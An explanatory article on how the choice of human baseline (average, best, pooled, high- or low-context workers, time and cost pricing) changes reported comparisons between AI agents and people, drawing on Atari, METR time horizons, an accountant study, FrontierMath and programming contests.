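# Choosing human baselines for AI agents on economic tasks, and how much the choice changes the result

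## What is a human baseline, and what does it do?

A human baseline is the human result against which an evaluation compares an AI system's result. It can be a score, a working time, a price or a finished piece of work. A baseline allows claims about how the system compares with people, such as that it matches an expert, finishes in ten minutes what takes a professional four hours, or costs a few per cent of a wage. Such claims matter most for AI agents and economic tasks, because employers and governments may read them as evidence about jobs.

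An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code interpreter. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office and professional work, distinguishes the model from the harness. The model interprets information and proposes actions, while the harness is the surrounding software that gives the model context, carries out the actions and manages memory. An economic task is work that someone does, or could do, for pay, such as reconciling a month's invoices or fixing a bug in a company's website. When a firm delegates such a task to an agent, the firm states what it wants, the agent works on the firm's files and records, and a person or a program checks the result.

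An agent's raw score is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose an agent passes 62% of the checks on a set of bookkeeping tasks. If working bookkeepers pass 95%, the agent shouldn't be trusted with the books. If they pass 50%, perhaps because the instructions are vague, it already does better than they do. The score depends on both the agent's ability and the difficulty of the tasks, and a human result on the same tasks helps to separate the two. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models build working agents for business users, gives some idea of how much task difficulty can affect scores. Human and AI scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across its tasks, so people tended to do badly where the AI did badly.

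A baseliner is a person who does a benchmark's tasks so that researchers can measure a human baseline. Normalisation is the next step, in which researchers express the AI's score, time or cost as a ratio to the human baseline or as a difference from it.

### Four kinds of baseline

The most direct human baseline is the score people get when they do the same tasks as the AI and are scored by the same procedure. *AppSci-Bench* notes that such baselines are rarer in evaluations of agents than one might expect. In its own baseline, two people attempted each task, neither of whom had written it. They had a soft limit of four hours and access to the same simulated business user and development environment as the agent. The agent trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either. But the participants could also use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant,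 running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent. The "human" score therefore describes people with access to an AI assistant, which is a sensible baseline for a software firm in 2026 but a poor one for measuring what people can do unaided.

The baseline can instead be a working time. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, timed 20 people who had been screened for basic office skills and worked without help from a language model. The baseline for each task is the mean of the two shortest valid times. If five people took 40, 50, 70, 90 and 150 minutes (invented figures), the baseline would be 45 minutes, although the average person took 80. This rule keeps one very slow attempt from distorting the result, but it also means that a baseline meant to describe a junior worker describes a fast one.

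Timing people is expensive, and many evaluators estimate the time instead. In *AlphaEval* (2026), which covers tasks from companies' production use, an AI estimated that the whole set would take 3,240 hours of human work. Experts corrected this to 2,420 hours, a quarter lower, mainly because the AI had overestimated software development hours by a factor of 2.6. Human times, measured or estimated, are also used to calculate an AI's time horizon, the length of task at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate.

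A human baseline can also be a price, such as the amount a client paid a freelancer to fix a bug. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a benchmark, SWE-Lancer, that uses freelance payments this way. Other benchmarks calculate the price from wages. *JobBench* (2026) describes one, $OneMillion-Bench, that prices each of 400 expert tasks by multiplying the hours a senior expert would need by the market wage. Any error in the hours then affects the price. When the experts cut the *AlphaEval* hours by a quarter, the estimated value of the tasks fell from $217,000–$326,000 to $154,000–$231,000.

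Finally, the baseline can be a finished piece of work. GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, compares the AI's output with a reference deliverable, which a human professional produced for the same task. For example, a grader might read two memos on the same legal question, one by a lawyer and one by an agent, and judge which is better. Evaluators then count how often graders judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

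### The arithmetic

For scores, times and costs, normalisation takes one of four basic forms:

- score ratio = AI score ÷ human score
- time ratio = AI time ÷ human time
- cost ratio = AI cost ÷ human cost
- human-normalised score = (AI score − floor) ÷ (human score − floor)

A score ratio above 1 favours the AI, as do time and cost ratios below 1. Writers often invert the time and cost ratios, reporting a time ratio of 0.25 as "four times faster".

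The floor in the human-normalised score is the score earned by acting at random or doing nothing. On a quiz with four options per question, guessing earns about 25%. If a person scores 80% and an AI scores 62%, the plain ratio is 0.78. Subtracting the floor from both scores gives 37 ÷ 55, or 0.67. The difference is larger for weak systems: a program that only guesses gets 0.31 on the plain ratio and 0 on the normalised score. When the floor is zero, the plain ratio is enough. *VISTA* (2026), for example, divides an AI's score on one set of games by the human median for each game, so that the median person scores 100.

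In an invented example, an agent reconciles a company's invoices and earns 62 points out of 100, in 30 minutes, at a cost of $6. Handing back the file untouched would earn 10 points, because some entries were already correct. Two people do the same job. One is a temporary worker in their first week, paid $20 an hour, and the other is the company's bookkeeper, paid $45 an hour.

| | Temporary worker | Company bookkeeper |
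|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 90 |
| Time | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Cost of the job | $80 | $45 |
| Agent's score ratio | 1.24 | 0.69 |
| Agent's human-normalised score | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| Agent's time ratio | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Agent's cost ratio | 0.075 | 0.13 |

The agent's spreadsheet scores 30% better than one person's and 35% worse than the other's. The two people average 70 points, which gives the agent a human-normalised score of 0.87, so an evaluator who used the average would report "below human" for an agent that beat one of them. The temporary worker has the lower hourly wage but costs more for the whole job, so the agent appears to save more money when compared with that worker. None of these ratios includes the cost of finding and repairing the agent's errors.

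### How the practice grew up around Atari games

Human-normalised scores became familiar through video games. In February 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games from only the screen and the score. Averaging its raw scores would have made little sense, because games award points on very different scales. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, gives the example of Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and Chopper Command, where they run to 999,900. As Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) explained in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind instead subtracted the random-play score from DQN's score, divided the result by the difference between a professional human games tester's score and the random-play score, and multiplied by 100. Random play is then 0% and the tester 100%. DQN scored more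 than 75% in over half the games.

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the game Breakout the tester scored 31.8, random play 1.7 and DQN 401.2. DQN's human-normalised score is its margin over random play divided by the tester's, which is 399.5 ÷ 30.1, or about 1,330%. But the best recorded human score in Breakout is 864, and using it in place of the tester's score lowers DQN's human-normalised score to 46%.

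*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the scores of DeepMind's human tester with world records for 58 of 61 games. The median score of Rainbow, an agent that combined six improvements to DQN, was about 200% of the tester baseline but 4.2% of the record baseline, and Rainbow beat the record in two games. The paper also described the tester baseline as a beginner's, though DeepMind had called the same player a professional. Both labels are partly right, since the tester played games for a living but scored far below the records.

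People set records over hours of play, while evaluators usually stopped the agents after 30 minutes, but Toromanoff and colleagues found that lifting the time limit made little difference. When they retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, its median was 2.61% of the record baseline with the 30-minute limit and 2.83% with practically no limit. Changing the human baseline from an ordinary gamer to the record holder, by contrast, moved the median by a factor of nearly 50. A more serious problem with using records is that a record is the best of a great many attempts by a great many players, so it marks what is humanly possible and is a poor guide to how well a typical person plays. A table in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) shows that the ordinary gamer's score averages 13% on the record scale.

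The result also depends on how the scores are summarised across games. In Video Pinball the tester scored 17,668 and random play 15,721, so the denominator of the normalised score is under 2,000 points. The record is above 89 million, or roughly 4.6 million per cent on the tester's scale. That one game accounts for most of the 99,300% that Toromanoff and colleagues report as the mean for all the records. Their median is 4,400%. Some researchers cap each game at 100% to limit the effect of such outliers. Fan points out that this can change which program wins, as when Agent57 beat a rival, MuZero, on capped scores but trailed it on both the mean and the median of uncapped ones. Fan also objects that Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames of play, equivalent to 52.7 years without a break, which no human player has had.

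Later programs did better on both scales but did not settle the argument. The program in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the tester in all 57 games of the standard set. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported a mean human-normalised score of 10,078%, and its agents beat the world record in 24 of the 57 games. Both "a hundred times human level" and "short of the best human in most games" were fair descriptions of that result.

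The same decisions came up again with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation. It counts the actions a player needs to finish each level and squares the ratio of the human count to the AI's, so an AI that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 earns 1%. At first the baseline was the second-best person's count on each level. The foundation then changed it to the median count among people who finished the level, partly because one lucky run could set the standard, and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the two changes together raised scores by only half a percentage point.

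The method of pricing human work mattered far more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. The higher-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Participants in the human study received $115 for a session of about nine games, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* converts to $12.78 a game before bonuses. By that measure, the AI cost about 27 times as much as a person. ARC Prize also prices the energy a brain uses at the equivalent cost of electricity, 0.067 cents a game, which raises the ratio to about half a million. The fee is the better match for an economic question, because people can't be hired for the price of the energy their brains use.

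Any human baseline thus depends on who the people are, their working conditions, and how the evaluator combines their results and prices their time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, says developers should disclose much of this: the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the resources they had, and the reason for choosing the summary figure if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the AI.

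## Which people are measured, and how well do they know the work?

An evaluator who recruits baseliners also decides what to pay them, how long to give them, which tools to allow and how much they should already know about the work. The table shows whether each choice usually raises or lowers the baseline.

| Choice | Effect on the human baseline | How the AI then looks |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled or experienced people | Higher scores, shorter times | Worse |
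| Recruiting through the evaluator's professional network | Often a stronger group than the occupation as a whole | Worse |
| Flat hourly pay | Longer times | Better |
| Bonuses for speed and success | Shorter times, more abandoned attempts | Worse |
| A tight time limit | Lower scores, but also shorter recorded times if only finishers count | Better on score, worse on time |
| An AI assistant or other good tools | Higher scores, shorter times | Worse |
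| Already knowing the project | Higher scores, much shorter times | Worse |

A time limit can make the human baseline look weaker or stronger, depending on whether the evaluator measures scores or completion times. If a report takes most people six hours and the evaluator allows three, most will hand in half a report, which lowers the average score. But if the evaluator records times only for those who finish, the baseline comes from the few fastest writers, and the task appears to take three hours or less.

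It is easier to say which way each of these conditions shifts the result than by how much, because few evaluations vary one condition while holding the others fixed. Most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that made different choices.

### Twelve accountants at month end

A study of accountants that Mercor published on 1 October 2026 combines several of these choices. Mercor hires professionals to help train and test AI models and sells the data they produce. It told Fortune (2026) that it had taken on 30,000 contractors in the previous year. For this study, it hired 12 licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) with an average of about five and a half years' experience (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*).

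The accountants worked through four scenarios from the month-end close, when a company brings its books up to date. In each one, they searched a company's working files for the right numbers, did the calculations and handed in a table of results. Mercor had meant to measure how much AI assistance helped them. But the models scored perfectly by themselves, which left no room for improvement, so Mercor compared accountants working without AI with models working alone.

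The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. It cost $0.21 for each rubric criterion it met (a rubric lists the points on which graders mark the work). At the median wage of a US accountant, the accountants cost $10.35 per criterion, or 49 times as much.

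The professionals who wrote the tasks expected people to find them hard, predicting that a junior accountant would score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The next table shows Claude's advantage recalculated for those two scores and for the best human result. Only the cost in the second row comes from Mercor. The other three costs assume that people with a different score would have worked just as long for the same wage.

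| Human baseline | Score | Claude's score ratio | Human cost per criterion | Multiple of Claude's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' expectation for a junior | 30% | 3.3 | $12.77 | 61 |
| Average of the 12 accountants | 37% | 2.7 | $10.35 | 49 |
| Authors' expectation for a mid-level accountant | 55% | 1.8 | $6.96 | 33 |
| Best result in the study | about 90% | 1.1 | $4.26 | 20 |

Claude scores higher than the humans in every row, but the ratio of its score to theirs falls from more than 3 to about 1.1. Its cost advantage falls to a third of its largest value, even though the wage stays the same, because more accurate people give more correct answers for the same pay.

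The choice of human baseline has less effect on the date at which AI overtook accountants. OpenAI's o3 passed the 37% baseline in spring 2025. GPT-5, released that August, reached about 69%, well above the 55% that the task authors expected of a mid-level accountant. Raising the baseline from 37% to 55% therefore delays the date by a few months at most.

Mercor calls the participants "junior accountants" in its headline, but says in its page title for search engines that the models outscored "CPAs". Both terms fit a licensed accountant with five years' experience, but an employer might expect a junior accountant to make these mistakes and a CPA to catch them.

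The conditions also had a lot to do with the low scores. Barton notes that the tasks were harder because people worked without coworkers or accumulated knowledge of the job. In a company, an accountant who can't tell whether a payment belongs to September or October can ask a colleague or remember how the firm treated the same supplier last year. The scoring then magnified each mistake. Mercor had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, and they had come to contain easily missed details that fed into one another. For example, someone who overlooks an unpaid bill also gets the expense total, the profit and the tax wrong, and so fails three criteria. One of the task authors said the traps were realistic but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results."

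More experienced people could evidently solve such problems. The tasks were simplified versions of ones in the APEX-Accounting benchmark (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). More than 40 accounting professionals wrote and solved the originals. They had a median of 11 years' experience, and Mercor (2026) says that more than half had worked at one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. Their solutions serve as an answer key but aren't a fair human score, because people who write a problem know where its traps are. The harder originals are also difficult for AI. Benchek and colleagues report that the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4% on the full set of 160 tasks. Mercor has published no comparable human average for that set, and says a single person couldn't complete some modern benchmark tasks without the time and help that went into building them.

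Mercor sells benchmarks and expert data to the companies whose models it tests, so a dramatic result advertises its tests. But Barton is frank about the study's limits, says the tasks happened to test what models do best, and reports that the company considered not publishing because it feared people would misread the result. The finding that Claude did these four tasks perfectly looks solid. The 37% is a much weaker guide to accountants in general, because it comes from 12 people working alone, in unfamiliar files, under a scoring rule that punished small errors heavily.

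### The people METR timed

The best-known human working times in AI evaluation come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and used the times to calculate AI time horizons, such as about 110 minutes for o3. If the people had been twice as fast on every task, o3's horizon would have been half as long.

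*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, describes METR's human baseliners as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

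In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that this group is far too small and unusual, all from one social network, to represent software engineers as a whole. Witkin concentrates on HCAST, the METR collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the 2025 paper, including nearly all of those lasting between a minute and five hours. METR found the 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. They made 563 attempts, about four each, and the paper used 286 successful ones. That is roughly three per task, and some people supplied times for several tasks.

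With three people per task, the time for any single task might be far off, but some times will be too long and others too short, so many of these errors cancel across 97 tasks. A bias shared by the whole group doesn't cancel. If METR's contacts are faster than typical engineers, as the objection to its recruitment implies, the task times are too short, and METR has understated the AI's horizon relative to an ordinary engineer.

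The other problem Witkin raises has the opposite effect. METR paid baseliners $50–$100 an hour, so people who took longer earned more. METR also paid bonuses, which complicate the point. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest finisher received a further bonus of their full hourly rate times the same average.

Take an invented baseliner who earns $80 an hour, on a task that takes people four hours on average:

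- Finishing first, in three hours, pays $240 in wages, $160 for success and $320 for speed, or $720 in all.
- Finishing in five hours, behind someone else, pays $400 in wages and $160 for success, or $560.
- Giving up after two hours pays $160.

Someone with a good chance of being the fastest loses money by working slowly. But only one person per task can win the speed bonus, and anyone who doesn't expect to win it gains $80 for every extra hour, unless they could spend that hour on other paid work. The scheme therefore gives the strongest baseliners a reason to work quickly and gives the rest much less of one. Slower work would lengthen the human baseline and make the AI look better, though no one has measured how much this happened.

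Paying for success also gives people a reason to abandon hard tasks. In the example, success was worth at least $160 on top of wages, so a baseliner who was making no progress would do better to switch tasks. A software developer who wrote one of the HCAST tasks raised this problem in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. METR let people drop tasks, generally stopped them at eight hours, and averaged only the successful times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

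The contributor trusted METR's estimated times even less. No baseliner finished the contributor's own task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had hired. METR paid both of them more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for the playtester's honesty but dislikes the incentive, and points out that METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

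To see how much this mattered, the contributor reproduced METR's analysis and then removed every task with an estimated time. The trend barely changed, and both versions projected that AI agents would reach month-long tasks before 2030. One possible reason is that the estimated tasks were mostly too hard for any AI of the time, so it made little difference whether METR recorded 10 hours or 18. The contributor warned that the estimates would start to matter as agents began to succeed at the long tasks. METR now says that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks.

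Two of the METR paper's authors replied to the contributor. One explained that METR had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive. METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining, and the author wished it had baselines for every task. The other said METR was most confident that horizons on its tasks were growing exponentially, less confident about the exact growth rate, still less about the exact length of any horizon, and least about how far the results applied to real software work.

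That ranking is a reasonable answer to part of Witkin's criticism. If all the baseliners were 30% too fast, for example, every horizon would shrink by about the same proportion and the growth rate would stay the same. But the criticism still applies when someone quotes a horizon in hours as a fact about AI and human engineers, because that number depends heavily on which engineers were measured.

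### Newcomers and people who know the project

METR's baseliners are low-context workers, who are skilled but new to the project. High-context workers already know the project well. Suppose a company's billing system rounds some invoices wrongly. The engineer who built the system knows which file to open and fixes the fault in an hour. A freelancer of equal skill spends seven hours learning how the system works and one hour on the fix. If an agent fixes faults like this half the time, its 50% time horizon is eight hours when measured against the freelancer and one hour when measured against the engineer.

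METR chooses newcomers because it wants tasks that are fair to both people and AI agents, and an agent also starts without knowledge of the project. It therefore writes self-contained tasks and gives both the same instructions. Real work draws on past conversations, unwritten know-how and familiarity with the code, which an evaluator can't easily give to a contractor or an agent. METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert takes, because professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs know much more about it. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

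Naam's post *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) cites an estimate that a specialist who knows the area may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If the specialist is ten times as fast, an agent with a ten-hour horizon by METR's measure would have a one-hour horizon measured against that specialist.

Both times are valid baselines, but for different decisions. A company deciding whether to send a job to a freelancer or an agent should use the freelancer's time, while one considering whether an agent could replace the engineer who built its billing system should use that engineer's.

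An evaluator can also use a high-context standard without timing anyone. Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on its employees' regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it sets for staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The agents had to gather context for themselves, as a new employee would, and meet expectations set for people who already had it. Both requirements make the test harder than METR's, so we can't tell from the 65% score how much of the shortfall came from missing context and how much from the work itself.

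### What agents manage inside AI companies

The companies that build AI agents now publish some figures on how their own staff use them. These come from real work and so avoid the artificial setting of a benchmark, but they introduce difficulties of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave success rates for the tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
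|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The times in the left-hand column are an AI classifier's estimates, and no researcher was timed. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, describes the method. The classifier reviewed the work sessions, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. In the September data, people had stepped in to help at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, whereas the November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

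When task length doubled, success fell by only 11 percentage points, from 46% to 35%, which implies that agents also fail at many short tasks. A logistic curve (an S-shaped curve of success against task length) drawn through the two October figures, using the midpoint of each length range, puts success at 50% for tasks of about two and a quarter hours and at 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes. Two points can't fix a curve precisely, but the calculation shows how the same data can support both the claim that agents complete about half of two-hour tasks and the claim that they are reliable on tasks of about a quarter of an hour.

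Naam also estimates that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time is 16 minutes. He used the company's fuller data and raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. For Google, which published a similar chart, the figure is about nine minutes. He compared both with the 80% horizons that METR's tests would be expected to give for models of the same strength, which were 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours). Naam concludes that charts based on METR's tasks are badly misleading about real work.

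The gap looks smaller if it is measured at 50% success and in months. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's own tasks. The rough curve for OpenAI's agents in October 2026 gives about the same figure. By this comparison, agents at work were about 14 months behind agents on the benchmark. That sounds less alarming than a factor of 33, but it rests on the same shaky estimates of human time.

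### How much of the gap is context?

If people who know the work are ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, context explains a factor of 10 and leaves factors of 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google unexplained. If they are only three times as fast, the unexplained factors are between 11 and 14. Because the tenfold figure is described as an upper limit, context alone probably can't explain everything Naam found.

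Missing context can also lower the agent's success rate. If a researcher asks an agent to rerun last week's experiment with the change the team agreed on, the agent has to work out which experiment and which change, and may guess wrong. A colleague who was at the meeting already knows and needs 20 minutes, so knowledge of the project also shortens the human time. The effect on the agent's success rate is much weaker in METR's tests, since the instructions are meant to contain what anyone needs. Naam's allowance for ambiguous requests may remove part of this effect from the OpenAI figure.

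Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A constant difference in context can't explain the slower growth, because if insiders are always ten times as fast, every horizon is ten times shorter and the growth rate stays the same. Perhaps the insiders' advantage grows with the length of the task, since a month-long project involves more history and more unwritten decisions than an afternoon's bug fix. Otherwise, something besides context must be slowing the growth in the workplace figures.

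The kind of work is one possible explanation. Agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The staff and the company are the same, so project knowledge probably varies less than these rates do. Some of the difference must come from task length, because checking on a training run is presumably quicker than writing a serving system.

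METR's tasks come from the easier end of this range, because they are well specified and a program can check the answers. METR says agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of automatic checks. Witkin points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That result is old for this field, but newer evidence points the same way. In November 2026 METR updated its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include work that calls for judgment, such as designing an evaluation of AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*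 (2026).

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. According to Infobae (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the rise in success since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. They may have learned which requests work. They may instead be giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the success rates would understate the progress. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay fixed.

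The remaining uncertainty is in the estimated times, and it could change the result about as much as context does. If OpenAI's classifier overestimates by a factor of 2.6, as the AI did on software work in *AlphaEval*, its agents' tasks take people about six minutes, not 16, and Naam's factor of 33 grows to about 86. If the classifier underestimates by the same factor, the tasks take about 42 minutes and Naam's factor falls to 13. Estimates for long tasks are even less certain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes a programming task that Claude Opus 4.7 completed in 14 hours and that METR and Epoch thought would take a person between two and 17 weeks.

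The METR-style horizons in Naam's comparison are also estimates. He derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. After a tenfold allowance for context, a factor of three or four remains, which is equivalent to between eight and ten points. An extrapolation error of that size would explain the remaining factor without any difference in the kind of work.

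## Does the AI face the average worker, the best worker or a team?

When several people attempt the same task, an evaluator has to turn their results into one baseline. With a group as uneven as Mercor's accountants, the baseline depends heavily on the method.

### Ways of combining several people's results

Suppose four people take 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours to write the same report, and an agent takes 3 hours.

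| Human baseline | Hours | Agent's time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.75 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 3.9 | 0.76 |
| Median | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| Fastest person | 2 | 1.5 |

The agent takes 37% less time than the mean and 50% more than the fastest person.

The mean is useful for budgeting, because a firm that gives many such reports to people like these will pay for an average of 4.75 hours per report. But the slowest person accounts for more than half of the total hours. The median, halfway between the two middle times, would stay at 3.5 even if that person had taken 100 hours. The geometric mean, which METR uses for its human times, multiplies the four times together and takes the fourth root. This reduces the influence of a very slow attempt without ignoring it. The geometric mean suits working times because they tend to differ by multiples, with one person taking twice as long as another.

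An evaluator who wants a strong baseline can use the best person overall or the best attempt on each task. Suppose Ana scores 90 on a contract and 40 on a tax memo, while Ben scores 50 and 80. Each averages 65, so that is the score of the best person overall. The best attempts on the two tasks average 85, which is higher than either person's average. This second baseline represents a firm that always gives each job to whoever will do it best.

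When tasks are scored only as right or wrong, a baseline built from the best attempt on each task is the share of tasks that at least one person solved. If five people each solve 30% of tasks and their successes are independent, all five fail on 17% of tasks (0.7⁵), so the baseline is 83%. It would be 51% with two people and 97% with ten, so an evaluator can raise the baseline just by recruiting more people.

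People tend to find the same tasks hard. Suppose 40% of the tasks are beyond all five people, and each person has a 50% chance on each of the rest. Each still solves 30% on average, but the share of tasks that at least one of them solves is only 58%, compared with 83% if their successes were independent. If all five solve exactly the same tasks, that share is 30%. Specialists can do better than 83%, because they can cover different tasks.

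### Eight teams at the FrontierMath competition

In 2025 Epoch AI measured both an average and a pooled human score on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the competition, held at MIT for about 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 questions, with internet access but no generative AI.

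The eight teams solved between 13% and 26% of the questions, with an average of 19%. Counting every question that at least one team solved, the teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team but well below the combined result. These percentages are based on small counts, as o4-mini solved five questions, the average team solved 4.4, and the teams combined solved eight.

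If the teams' successes had been independent, eight teams with a 19% chance on each question would have solved about 81% between them. They actually solved 35%, which shows that they mostly solved the same questions.

Four of the five subject areas needed specialists, and no team had experts in all four, so the average team score understates what a fully staffed team could do. The pooled score makes up for the missing specialists but gives the humans up to eight attempts at each question, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score on the competition would be 20–30%.

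The competition also had a larger share of research-level questions than the full benchmark (70% against 40%), so Epoch AI recalculated the scores to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty.

| | Average team | At least one team | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition questions | 19% | 35% | 22% |
| Recalculated for the full benchmark's mix | 30% | 52% | about 37% |
| Measured on the full benchmark | – | – | 19% |

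Recalculating raises every score but leaves o4-mini between the two human baselines. It falls below both only if its measured score of 19% is compared with the recalculated human scores. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment because it predicts 37% for o4-mini, well above the measured score, and so may also be wrong about people.

Epoch AI concluded at the time that the most informative human baseline for the whole benchmark was between 30% and 50%. It said AI was not yet clearly superhuman but would probably pass that range by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025. The most comparable human figure is the pooled 52%, which also counts a problem as solved if anyone solved it once. But the 57% combines many runs of many models, so it is a poor guide to what one model could do in one attempt.

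### The best expert on each task

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) used a stronger human baseline, and AI still beat it. The benchmark tested how well AI models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. Its baseline was the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. The attempts came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, with at least two experts per task and three on average.

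The experts and models worked under the same conditions. They described experiments, and a separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI models, and 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its human-normalised final score, with a deliberately weak solution as the floor, was only 1.14, against 1 for the best expert. The model reached a similar result with much less chip time, so the same runs could be reported as "more than twice as good" or "14% better". The multiplier is also partly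 indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converted the results into human terms.

Jaffe and Sherburn's method favored the experts because it averaged six runs of each model on each task but took the best of two or more human attempts. Every model would look better against the average expert. How much better is unclear, because human performance varied widely and the published sensitivity checks include no average-expert baseline.

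Compute multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, so if the best attempt were twice as efficient as a typical one (an invented figure), switching between them would move the date at which AI overtook the experts by about three months. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the same factor of two on that measure would move the date by more than a year. The choice matters most for models close to the baseline. Opus 4.8, with a multiplier of 0.84, fell slightly short of the best experts and may well have beaten the average one.

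### Contests with hundreds of rivals

Programming contests make it easy to compare baselines because many people or teams attempt identical problems under the same rules. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 university teams competed on 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, according to *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025). The human baselines come from the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025).

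| Human baseline | Problems solved | OpenAI's score ratio | Google's score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 6.4 | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| Median team | 6 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Best team | 11 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| At least one of the 139 teams | 11 | 1.09 | 0.91 |

OpenAI's system beats every baseline in the table. Google's system is far ahead of the average team but behind the best one, although it outscored 136 of the 139 teams and solved a problem that no team did. The best team and the pooled teams tie in this contest because the winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved every problem that any team solved. Even the average team is a strong baseline, since all 139 had qualified through regional rounds.

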